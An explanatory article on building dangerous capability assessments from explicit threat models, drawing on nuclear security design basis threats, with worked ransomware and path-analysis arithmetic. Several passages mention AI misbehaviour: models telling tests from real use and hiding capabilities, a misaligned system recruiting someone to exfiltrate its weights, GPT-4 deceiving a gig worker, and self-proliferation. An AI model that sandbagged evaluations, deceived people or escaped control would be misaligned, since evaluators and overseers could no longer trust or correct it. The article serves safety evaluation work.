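# Deriving dangerous capability assessments from explicit threat models

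## What a threat model contains and how an assessment follows from it

A dangerous capability assessment examines whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm or could cause it on its own. Severe harm here means harm on the scale of a biological weapons attack or the sabotage of critical infrastructure. The assessment usually takes place before release, and developers use the results to decide whether to release the system and which safeguards it needs. Before they can choose any tests, they need a threat model, which is an explicit description of how the harm would come about: who would act, with what resources, through which steps, against which defences and with what outcome.

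### Why assessors test something other than the harm

Nobody can directly test whether an AI system lets a novice start an epidemic, because that would mean letting a novice try. The historical record is a poor substitute. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is very little data on harm traceable to AI systems, with a partial exception for biology, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk so far. Realistic tests also carry risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the evaluators had the model write deceptive messages to a real gig worker, and warns that a badly run test of whether a system can spread copies of itself could cause it to do so.

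Assessors therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for harmful steps. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning that Google DeepMind uses. If the developer's own staff try to misuse the system and cannot produce even a proxy for the harm, then an outsider will not produce the real harm. They call this argument naive as it stands, since an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. The proxy task may also be a poor match for the harmful step. A threat model lets other people check the match, because it ties each proxy task to a particular step that a particular actor would have to complete.

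### The parts of a threat model

The running example is an invented crime in which a low-skilled criminal group breaks into a mid-sized company's network and holds its data for ransom. It is far less grave than the catastrophes that developers mostly worry about, but it has every part that a threat model needs.

| Part | What the designer has to settle | The ransom example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and intent | Who pursues the harm, and why | Four people with no training in computer security, who want money |
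| Resources | Skill, money, time, tools and access at the start | A few thousand dollars, a few months, and whatever help anyone can find or buy |
| Target | Whom or what the actor attacks | A company of 400 employees that looks easy to enter and able to pay |
| Ordered steps | The stages between the starting position and the harm | Choose a company, enter its network, spread to the machines that matter, lock the data, collect payment |
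| Role of the AI system | Which steps it helps with, as adviser, tool or operator | The group consults a general-purpose model at every step and hands some of the work over to it |
| Defences | What stands in the way, and who reacts | Standard security software, a small IT staff, backups of uncertain quality |
| Outcome and scale | The kind of harm, its unit and its size | Ransom, repairs and lost business, in dollars per year across all such groups |
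| Stated assumptions | What the designer takes for granted | No insider helps the group, and the public can use the AI model |

The threat actor is whoever pursues the harm, and the harm pathway is the ordered series of steps. The threat model covers a family of crimes. A threat scenario is one concrete instance, with a specific group, company and sequence of steps.

The resources row sets the baseline, which is what the actor could achieve without the AI system, using everything else available. Uplift is the improvement the system gives over that baseline. If the four criminals could get equally good advice from a search engine, the uplift is close to zero, even if the model's answers look impressive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses this comparison to help decide which risks deserve special rules. The first criterion in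 its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is that a model adds risk beyond that of a similarly effective existing tool.

Designers are probably most tempted to skip the last row. If a designer assumes an alert IT staff, but most companies of that size have nobody watching at night, every later estimate will be too low, and a reviewer can catch the mistake only if the assumption is written down. A threat model may also leave things out on purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes Meta's explanation that its scenarios cover only an "essential part of the end-to-end pathway" because so much of the full pathway lies outside the AI model. This choice is defensible, but the review says Meta could identify the individual steps of each pathway more precisely, and without those steps it is hard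 for an outsider to judge whether the chosen part is essential.

### Risk as three questions

A threat model describes how harm could happen. To get from there to a risk, one needs to know how likely it is and how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

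R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it makes very different situations look the same. Ten ransom attacks a year at $1 million each and a 1% annual chance of a single $1 billion attack both come to $10 million a year. A regulator might well treat those two differently, but couldn't tell from the single number that there was a choice to make.

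Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from risk, which depends on safeguards as well. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it by rowboat is much riskier than crossing it by liner. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize AI developers' safety policies because their thresholds refer to what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. For cyber attacks, they break the risk down into the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per successful attack.

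Put invented numbers on the ransom example. A hundred groups make five attempts a year each. Choosing a company always works. After that, the group gets into the network half the time, spreads to the important machines in 10% of the cases where it got in, locks the data in 80% of the cases that remain, and gets paid in half of those. The chance of going all the way is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2%. That makes ten successful attacks a year and, at $1 million each, $10 million in damage. An AI system that made entry certain would only double this figure, since half the attempts get in anyway. A system that raised the chance of spreading from 10% to 40% would quadruple it. Spreading is the bottleneck, the step whose difficulty or cost does most to keep the actor from finishing, and it is where uplift would matter most. (The sum holds the number of groups and attempts fixed. Cheap, competent help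 might draw in new groups, which is one reason to estimate those factors separately.)

Critics of an early reactor safety study argued that its result could not be trusted because any list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and added an "other" category for scenarios nobody had thought of, to which the analyst must also assign a probability. They noted that the analyst always has one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. This evidence is weaker for AI than for reactors, because a lack of incidents with last year's systems is little evidence about systems that can do more. Capability assessment has the related term "coverage gap", which means a pathway to harm that no test examines, whether because nobody imagined it or because nobody got round to testing it.

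### From a scenario to a claim about risk

The designer now works down from the story to something measurable, and then back up to a conclusion:

scenario → bottleneck → sub-capability → proxy task → score → claim about risk

Each arrow rests on an assumption that could be false.

A designer who derives a bottleneck from the scenario assumes that this step is what stops such actors and that they have no easy way around it. But groups that cannot spread through a network may settle for the files on the first machine they reach and demand a smaller ransom. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists wrongly specified bottlenecks among the method's known limitations, because a model can fail the test for the supposed bottleneck and still help an attacker in ways that nobody evaluated.

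The next part of a threat model is the reason the step is hard. A sub-capability is a single ability that the step requires and that assessors can test separately. For spreading through a network, it might be the ability to plan and carry out a series of actions on an unfamiliar system. This part of the threat model assumes that the actors fail because they lack an ability that an AI system could supply. If the four criminals fail because they lose their nerve or run out of money, testing the model's skill is irrelevant. The model also doesn't need every ability that the pathway requires, since, as Shevlane and colleagues observe, the user can sometimes supply a missing one or hire someone who has it. Enabling capabilities, such as working for a long time without supervision, are abilities that appear in so many threat models that assessors test them in their own right.

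The proxy task in the ransom example could be a simulated company network in which the model has to reach one marked machine. The designer assumes that success there goes with success on real networks. This may not hold, because the test can be easier than a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists weaknesses that make it easier, including simulated networks with no defenders and exercises that give the model an explicit objective, when a real attacker has to work out what to target. A designer who wants advance notice may add a precursor task, an easier task that a system should pass some time before it acquires the dangerous capability.

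The assessors then run the test. Suppose the model reaches the marked machine in 12 of 40 runs. This score is useful only if it reflects what the relevant actor could get out of the model, so the assessors need adequate elicitation, meaning prompting, tools or further training that draws out the model's best performance. Refusals and clumsy tools lower scores, while test solutions that leaked into the training data raise them. The model may also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

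The model's score of 12 out of 40 does not show that the criminals' success rate would rise from 10% to 30%, because the model worked alone, with no defenders, and the group might steer it well or badly. The last arrow needs an assumption about which score corresponds to which change in the real world, and the Frontier Model Forum counts this among the most challenging parts of such an assessment. One convention uses expert performance as the threshold and treats the bottleneck as intact if a novice with the model stays well below it. This assumes that danger starts only near expert level. Murray and colleagues instead ask experts to estimate how benchmark results should shift each number in the risk model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as test results come in. Both methods still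 depend on someone's judgement, but they record it so that others can challenge it.

Developers usually hope to make an inability argument, that the system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires. If the harm requires every step in a chain, developers need to show only that the system cannot get an actor past one of them. This makes the argument easier to support, but it fails if that step is not a real bottleneck. A high score does not prove that the system is dangerous, since other steps may still stop the actor, and developers typically respond to one with precautions or further tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. When tests cannot rule out such help, the inability argument fails, but nobody has yet shown that the danger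 is real.

An end-to-end test, one of the three assessment types the Forum distinguishes, covers all or much of the pathway, so evaluators don't have to guess the bottleneck. It still relies on the assumptions about proxies, elicitation and the meaning of the score.

### When the AI system is the actor

In the ransom example, people supply the intent. Shah and colleagues call this misuse, in which the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The same eight parts apply to both, but their contents change. For an AI actor, resources are the permissions, tools and computing power available to the system wherever it runs, and the target may be its own developer. The baseline loses its usual meaning because there is no actor without the system, so assessors ask what the system can do in absolute terms.

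Intent also becomes something to investigate. Shevlane and colleagues separate a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so, and propose different evaluations for each. Propensity is much harder to establish, because good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Their rule of thumb avoids this problem by treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A capability assessment can therefore proceed without settling the question of intent.

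A model's autonomy does not determine whether a case is misuse or misalignment. If the four criminals give one instruction and the model carries out the entire attack, the criminals are still the threat actor and the attack is still misuse. Some cases involve both. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.

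### Where the practice came from

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups, shaped much of the early field. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber offence to self-proliferation, and recommends that a set of evaluations cover as many plausible threat models as possible. It gives little guidance on how to derive a test from a threat model, and it lists unknown threat models as a limitation of the whole approach. The Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The first company frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, followed in late 2023, along with a primer from the research organisation METR. By mid-2025 more than a dozen developers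 had published a framework, and several had revised theirs.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe the resulting practice from the industry's point of view. In April 2025 the Forum set out the sequence in which developers pick a risk domain, write detailed threat scenarios with experts and build evaluations from them. Two months later it described threat modelling as an import from cybersecurity and national security. Nuclear security has its own version, the design basis threat, which is the official description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defeat. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to the AI system, or start from the system's abilities and work forward, and the Forum recommends doing both. In its more specific February 2026 guidance on cyber risk, the Forum finds members' thresholds converging on whether a model significantly helps non-experts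 carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can carry out a whole attack unaided. But the guidance only suggests that companies "consider" explicitly mapping threat models to evaluations, and it doesn't define how much help counts as "significant".

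## How nuclear security and counterterrorism design against a stated adversary

Nuclear plant owners face a problem similar to the AI developer's. They have little intelligence about attacks on plants, and they must decide how many guards to hire before one happens. Governments therefore write a description of an adversary, called the design basis threat, and require each site to plan against it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had one in its regulations since 1979.

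### Who writes the threat, and what goes in it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assigns the task of defining the adversary to the state rather than to plant operators. Its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, recommends that intelligence agencies, police, the military and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. An authority chosen by the government then screens out adversaries who lack the ability or the will to cause an unacceptable release of radiation. It groups the rest into types, adjusts the types for policy reasons and tailors them to particular sites. Plant operators comment on the result and work out attack scenarios for their own site.

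Several of the IAEA's rules would suit anyone who writes a threat model. Analysts shouldn't exclude an adversary because the existing guards would stop it, since an operator might later remove those guards if no listed adversary made them necessary. They should record why they excluded each adversary, and reconsider when new information arrives. When they merge several groups into one type, they should choose a combination of features that a real group could have, rather than just collecting the worst feature of each.

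The IAEA expects policy adjustments to raise the adversary's assumed capabilities out of caution about poor data and to lower them for cost-benefit reasons. The stated threat is therefore partly a forecast and partly a decision about how much protection to buy.

The guide ends with a blank template. The public US rule, 10 CFR 73.1 (*Purpose and scope*), covers much the same material in prose. The right-hand column gives the rule's terms for sabotage.

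| Attribute | IAEA template | Public US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | One figure for an armed group, another for an unarmed one | One or more groups, or separate individuals, through one or several entry points; no figure |
| Skill and resolve | Planning and technical skills; willingness to kill and to die | Military training, knowledge of what to attack, willingness to kill or be killed |
| Equipment | Weapons, explosives, tools, funding | Hand-held automatic weapons, explosives, land and water vehicles, vehicle bombs |
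| Insiders | Passive or active, violent or non-violent | Passive, active or both |
| Cyber | Software tools, expertise, persistence, influence over suppliers | "A cyber attack", with no further detail |

For security reasons, the NRC does not publish the detailed version, which includes the number of attackers, so outsiders cannot judge whether that number is sensible.

Some adversaries are too strong for any private guard force, so the IAEA asks each government to set a level of capability above which the state takes over the main responsibility. In the US, a 1967 provision excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Officials told the Government Accountability Office that the provision's drafters had been thinking of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida (*Nuclear Power Plants*, 2006). Attack from the air is also outside the design basis threat (World Nuclear News,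 *NRC updates terrorism regulations*), but a 2009 rule requires plants to have procedures for specific aircraft threats (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, 2014).

### The revision after September 2001

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the US design basis threat in the 1990s was a team of three people with one passive insider, who could supply information but took no part in the assault. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it raised the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and enlarged the bomb. It later wrote similar requirements into the general rule, *Design Basis Threat*.

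GAO reviewed how the NRC produced the 2003 version and called the process generally logical and well defined. For example, the NRC's threat analysts based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, and rejected a larger number because a larger group would be more likely to be caught before attacking. But GAO found that the analysts had collected comments from the nuclear industry while they were still assessing the intelligence. The industry's trade body objected to the proposed vehicle bomb, partly because some sites lacked the land to keep a bomb that large at a safe distance. The analysts cut the bomb to the size the trade body had suggested. The trade body also objected to several weapons, one of which it said would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, and the analysts dropped some of them.

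The NRC's commissioners then removed two more weapons, although the analysts had strong intelligence support for including them. The commissioners were entitled to consider what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle, but GAO objected that they had no written criteria for deciding this. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, though that was arguably the reason to have them.

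NRC officials attributed the analysts' changes to further study of the intelligence, and GAO claimed only that the process had created the opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it. But Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a House subcommittee that GAO had documented "inappropriate influence". Outsiders cannot tell from the published facts which account is right, because the same people were considering both the threat and the cost. The Department of Energy, which used similar intelligence for its comparable sites, included weapons that the NRC left out.

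One commissioner had proposed keeping the larger vehicle bomb in the design basis threat and exempting the sites that had no room to defend against it. That would have kept the weakness on record. The NRC later changed its procedure. According to GAO, the threat analysts now give senior management an initial assessment before anyone asks stakeholders for comments, and those comments go to a different branch.

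### Path analysis

Once a plant knows whom to expect, it has to work out whether its defences are good enough. Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, trace the routes that intruders could take and compare the time the intruders need with the time the guards need. Snell (2014) gives the basic formula for the effectiveness of the system:

P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

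The probability of interruption is the chance that the guards arrive in time to stop the intruders. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that guards who arrive in time kill, capture or drive off the intruders.

An alarm helps only if the intruders still need more time to finish than the guards need to reach them. The last point on the route where this holds is the critical detection point, and detection after it doesn't count. If the chances of detection up to that point are d₁, d₂, …, dₖ, then

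P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₖ)

In an invented example, an intruder passes alarms at a fence, an outer door and an inner door, which have detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. From the inner door, the intruder needs another 100 seconds to reach the target and sabotage it. If the guards take 90 seconds to respond, they can arrive in time after any of the three alarms. The chance that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.06, so the probability of interruption is 0.94. If the guards take 120 seconds, the third alarm comes too late and the probability of interruption drops to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.80. With a probability of neutralisation of 0.9, the slower response reduces the effectiveness of the whole system from about 0.85 to 0.72 with the same alarms.

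Sandia National Laboratories teaches this with a program called EASI, which treats the times as uncertain instead of applying a sharp cut-off. In a training exercise from its *Path Analysis* (2011), cutting the guards' response time from 146 to 90 seconds raises the probability of interruption from 0.54 to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the target then raises it to 0.99. After that, a new sensor on the fence makes no visible difference. This is the same reasoning about bottlenecks as in the ransom example, applied to defense.

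The size of the attacking force affects the probability that guards will neutralise it. In Snell's examples, ten guards facing seven attackers have a 0.9 chance of neutralising them, and four guards facing seven have a 0.06 chance. Even with perfect alarms, the plant in the second case would almost certainly lose. So a small change in the description of the adversary can make a large difference to whether a site passes.

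The method has weaknesses that also matter for AI. The formula assumes that the alarms fail independently, but an insider could disable them all at once. If there were a one in ten chance of that in the invented example, the 0.94 would fall to about 0.85. EASI also analyses one route at a time, so someone has to find the route with the lowest score, and a route that nobody thought of gets no score. Snell also warns about replacing numbers with labels such as "medium". Under the usual convention, a chain takes the label of its weakest part, so three steps that each have a 0.55 chance of success are rated "medium", even though the product of their probabilities is 0.17, which is "very low" on Snell's scale.

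### Force-on-force exercises

The NRC checks the paper analysis by staging mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force inspections. A trained team tries to reach the equipment that real saboteurs would have to destroy, using only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. An inspection typically includes three exercises over three days. After 2001, the NRC went from inspecting each site every eight years to every three.

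At one plant that GAO visited, mock attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises, even though the security measures looked impressive. In two of the exercises they reached their targets, though it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. One cause was that the guards knew how many attackers the design basis threat contains. Once they had accounted for that many, they left their outer posts and no longer covered the hole in the perimeter, so a real group with one extra member could have got in. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection.

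The exercises are also easier than a real attack in some respects, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Plants knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, attacks tended to begin soon after the agreed window opened, and at one inspection a lapse may have revealed the planned scenario to the guards. The NRC had recently approved a voluntary option in which a plant that clearly wins its first two exercises can face an adversary stronger than the design basis threat. This gives some idea of how quickly the defences fail beyond that level.

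### The dispute over probabilities of attack

Path analysis assumes that somebody attacks. It does not estimate how likely an attack is, which is the second of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) cites the "well-known difficulties" of characterising attack likelihood and proposes reasoning about margin instead.

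In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks using an event tree, a branching diagram in which experts assign a probability to each choice the terrorists make. In 2008 the National Research Council published a highly critical review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The reviewers objected that the tree treated terrorists' decisions like the random failures of a machine. They wanted models in which terrorists observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their own goals.

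Suppose, for example, that terrorists choose target A 70% of the time, where an attack would kill 100 people, and target B 30% of the time, where it would kill 80. The expected toll per attack is 94. The government then makes A invulnerable. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 24. But terrorists who notice the change will all go to B, and the toll will fall only to 80. A budget based on fixed probabilities would therefore overstate the benefit fivefold, at 70 lives saved per attack instead of 14.

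Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that the probabilities express the defender's uncertainty about what terrorists will do, and that analysts can get them from intelligence experts or game-theoretic models of the terrorists' choices. They also thought that no single method was likely to be enough, and that officials dividing a budget need some estimate. This is a fair answer to the example above if analysts re-estimate the probabilities whenever the defences change.

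In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that attackers can investigate their options before they act, so they may know things the defender doesn't. Suppose well-calibrated experts give a method a 20% chance of working. An attacker who tests it in private will use it only if it works, so nearly all the attacks that actually take place with this method will succeed. The 20% estimate is therefore the wrong number to plan with, even though it is well calibrated. Brown and Cox recommended choosing decisions that work reasonably well across the different probabilities attackers might be acting on.

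Brown and Cox seem to be right on this point, and a design basis threat is one crude way to follow their advice, since a plant can prepare for it without knowing how likely an attack is. But officials still consider likelihood when they decide what the threat should include. The NRC's analysts looked at how often terrorists had used a weapon, and the industry argued against including the larger vehicle bomb partly by calling it improbable.

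### What carries over to AI

The division of labour is probably the most useful thing to copy. Under the safety frameworks described earlier, the developer that writes the threat model usually also pays for the safeguards and loses revenue if it delays a release. GAO objected to a much milder version of this arrangement. A developer could at least have one team describe the adversary before another estimates what defending against it would cost. It could also list the adversaries it has decided not to plan for and who is supposed to deal with them. The direct equivalent of the rule against counting existing guards is to test what a model can do with its refusals removed.

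The arithmetic applies less well to general-purpose models. A nuclear plant has a fence, a known target and guards with a measurable response time. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know who the users are or what they intend to attack, and most of the defences along the pathway belong to other people. A system that stops 95% of attacks might be excellent for a plant that faces one attack in a century, but if a public model helped with 1,000 attempts and defences stopped 95% of them, it would still contribute to 50 successful attacks.

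A design basis threat treats the attackers' skill as a fixed input that the plant's defences don't change, whereas an AI system may supply some of that skill. People who assess AI systems also sort attackers into tiers by skill and resources, but a group that starts in one tier can perform like a group in the next with the system's help. They therefore have to describe the adversary twice, once without the system and once with it.

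## Specifying the actor and what it can already do

The phrase "a low-skilled criminal group" is too vague to build a test on. One evaluator might recruit computer science students to play the group and another might recruit people who have never used a command line, and the same AI model would seem to give very different amounts of help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared how twelve developers describe attackers in their safety policies and found little consistency. Magic, an AI coding company, specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other developers write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either term, and Nvidia doesn't describe an attacker.

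### Describing the actor without the AI system

Zhang's own proposal, a master's project, describes an actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column applies the attributes to the four criminals in the ransom example.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The ransom group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts through existing interfaces | Unlocks capabilities nobody thought possible | Lowest |
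| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Lowest |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | Over 100 people with institutional memory | Lowest |
| Equipment | Publicly available | Large purpose-built facilities | Lowest |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Second ($1,000 to $50,000) |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Fourth (one to six months) |

The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. The time tiers have a weaker basis because they combine how long terrorists plan with how long hackers stay inside a network undetected. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

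Even with definitions, the tiers are easy to misapply. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who has barely used AI beyond consumer chat interfaces. This experience fits the lowest tier for AI skill, but Zhang assigns the second, which is for people who run their own models. An evaluator who relied on the assigned tier would test the wrong kind of access.

The research organisation RAND had already ranked attackers in 2024, to help developers decide how well to guard their models' weights. As Zhang summarises them, its five tiers of operational capacity are:

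1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts, such as one security specialist with a few weeks and up to $10,000
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. leading cyber-capable institutions on standard operations
5. the top such institutions on their highest-priority operations

A single ranking is convenient, but it combines skill, staff, equipment, money and time, so it poorly describes actors who are strong in some of these and weak in others. The ransom group, for example, has the skill of an amateur but more time than RAND's lone professional.

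RAND's tiers are more useful for deciding what access the actor has to the AI model. Someone who uses a public interface faces the developer's filters and can lose the account. Someone who downloads open weights can remove the safeguards or find a copy with them already removed. Stolen weights give the same freedom with a model that the developer never released. Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that the actors who would gain most from help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be able to steal weights at the level of RAND's third tier. It is therefore reasonable to leave theft out of the description of these actors, though they could still get weights leaked by a more capable thief.

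The designer also has to decide how many failures the actor can tolerate. Zhang asks whether evaluators should give a model 5 attempts or 100. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% with five attempts (1 − 0.97⁵) and 95% with a hundred (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A hundred attempts is realistic for a group that sends malicious emails to hundreds of companies, but not for one whose first mistake will attract the police.

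Zhang's taxonomy covers only capacities, but NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, also covers intent. NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names the malicious task, the actors who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. Criminals and a state might make different uses of a model's ability to find software flaws, and NIST would give them separate profiles. For chemical and biological weapons, it separates states from three sample non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with PhD-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money.

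NIST also tells developers to consider how many such people exist and how willing they are to act. The AI model may affect both, for example by making a complicated weapon look manageable or by sparing someone the risk of recruiting collaborators.

### How the description determines the test

Once the actor is specific, many of the decisions about the test follow from it.

| Test choice | Four untrained criminals | State team |
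|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Untrained people without the new model | Working specialists without the new model |
| Tools | Whatever anyone can download, or buy for a few thousand dollars | Custom attack software and dedicated machines |
| Elicitation | Prompts, published tricks for avoiding refusals, ready-made modified models | Further training and custom software around the model |
| Time and budget | Several sessions over some weeks, little computing power | Months, with a great deal of computing power |
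| Main result | Steps the group can newly complete | Time and cost of each operation |

Evaluators can rarely match the actor exactly, since few can pay a team to work on one test for months. NIST recommends that they compensate by giving testers extra access or dividing the task into smaller parts, and that they allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the result. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could process more text, so a test on a small budget understates what a well-funded attacker would achieve.

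Zhang also suggests giving the model hints about what the actor already knows. Otherwise the model may fail at a step that a real expert could do without help, and evaluators would wrongly conclude that the model is useless to experts.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's existing resources to a partly built ladder. The AI system adds some of the missing rungs, so its effect depends on which ones are missing. The four criminals lack skill, so the model may let them do something they couldn't do before. A state team already has the skill and may gain mostly speed.

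Suppose a state team takes 30 days over each intrusion and succeeds 80% of the time. In 300 days it makes 10 attempts and succeeds in 8. With the model, each intrusion takes 6 days and the success rate is 84%, so the team makes 50 attempts and succeeds in 42. A test that recorded only the success rate would show an improvement of four percentage points and miss a fivefold increase in successful intrusions. (This assumes that the team has enough targets and that the model speeds up every stage.)

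### What 832 banned accounts show about skill

Descriptions like these assume that skill is a good guide to what an attacker will do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some evidence on whether this holds once attackers have AI. Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

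They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm and the actual or potential impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a high score. Defenders can therefore use the score to decide which cases deserve attention, but not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

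Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Across the whole sample, 560 accounts (67.3%) used it to write malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, the "spreading" step in the ransom example. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Over the same period, use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

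Skill made little difference to how many techniques actors used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, which IT-Online reprinted. Guru and colleagues found that skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The highest-scoring actor, behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. This actor differed from them in having software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human input.

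These results are a good reason not to assume that unskilled attackers will use AI for only a few simple things. They are weaker evidence that skill no longer matters, because a clumsy attempt at a technique counts the same as an expert one. There is also no count for the same people without AI, so the gap between 16 and 20 techniques may always have been small. Designers still need to record skill because it determines what the actor can do unaided, but they should be more careful about using it to rank how dangerous actors will be with the model.

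The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch and those who used other companies' models or open weights. If skilled attackers are better at hiding, those in the sample may be the careless ones, which could make the groups look more alike than they are. The figure for lateral movement may be low because attackers didn't want help with it, because Claude refused, or because Anthropic banned them before they got that far. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. Since nobody measured what these people could have done without Claude, we can't tell from the data how much uplift they got.

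### Choosing the baseline

To measure uplift, the designer has to decide what the actor would use instead of the model being assessed. The usual candidates are the internet without AI, earlier AI models and the best open-weight model. In the earlier ransom calculation, each percentage point added to the chance of spreading through the network led to one more successful attack a year. Suppose a new model raises that chance to 40%, resulting in 40 successful attacks a year.

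| Baseline | Chance of spreading | Attacks per year | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| Developer's previous model | 34% | 34 | 6 |
| Best open-weight model | 38% | 38 | 2 |

The internet baseline measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. The open-weight baseline is the natural choice for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it measures what that release would add. NIST likewise asks developers to count existing models among the tools attackers already have.

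But the baseline rises with every release. If five models in a row each add six attacks a year, each developer can truthfully report a small uplift over the previous model, while the total goes from 10 to 40. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Comparing the models with each other would have shown almost no difference, even though all of them might have greatly helped a novice.

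Developers should probably report uplift over both a fixed baseline without AI and the best current alternative. They also need to check that the actor could use that alternative. Open-weight models are fairly safe to count as alternatives because nobody can recall them, but the four criminals may not know how to run them. A developer's own previous model is less safe to count because the developer could withdraw it. Without an agreed baseline, two developers can publish uplift figures that look comparable but aren't.

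### Why an AI actor has no human baseline

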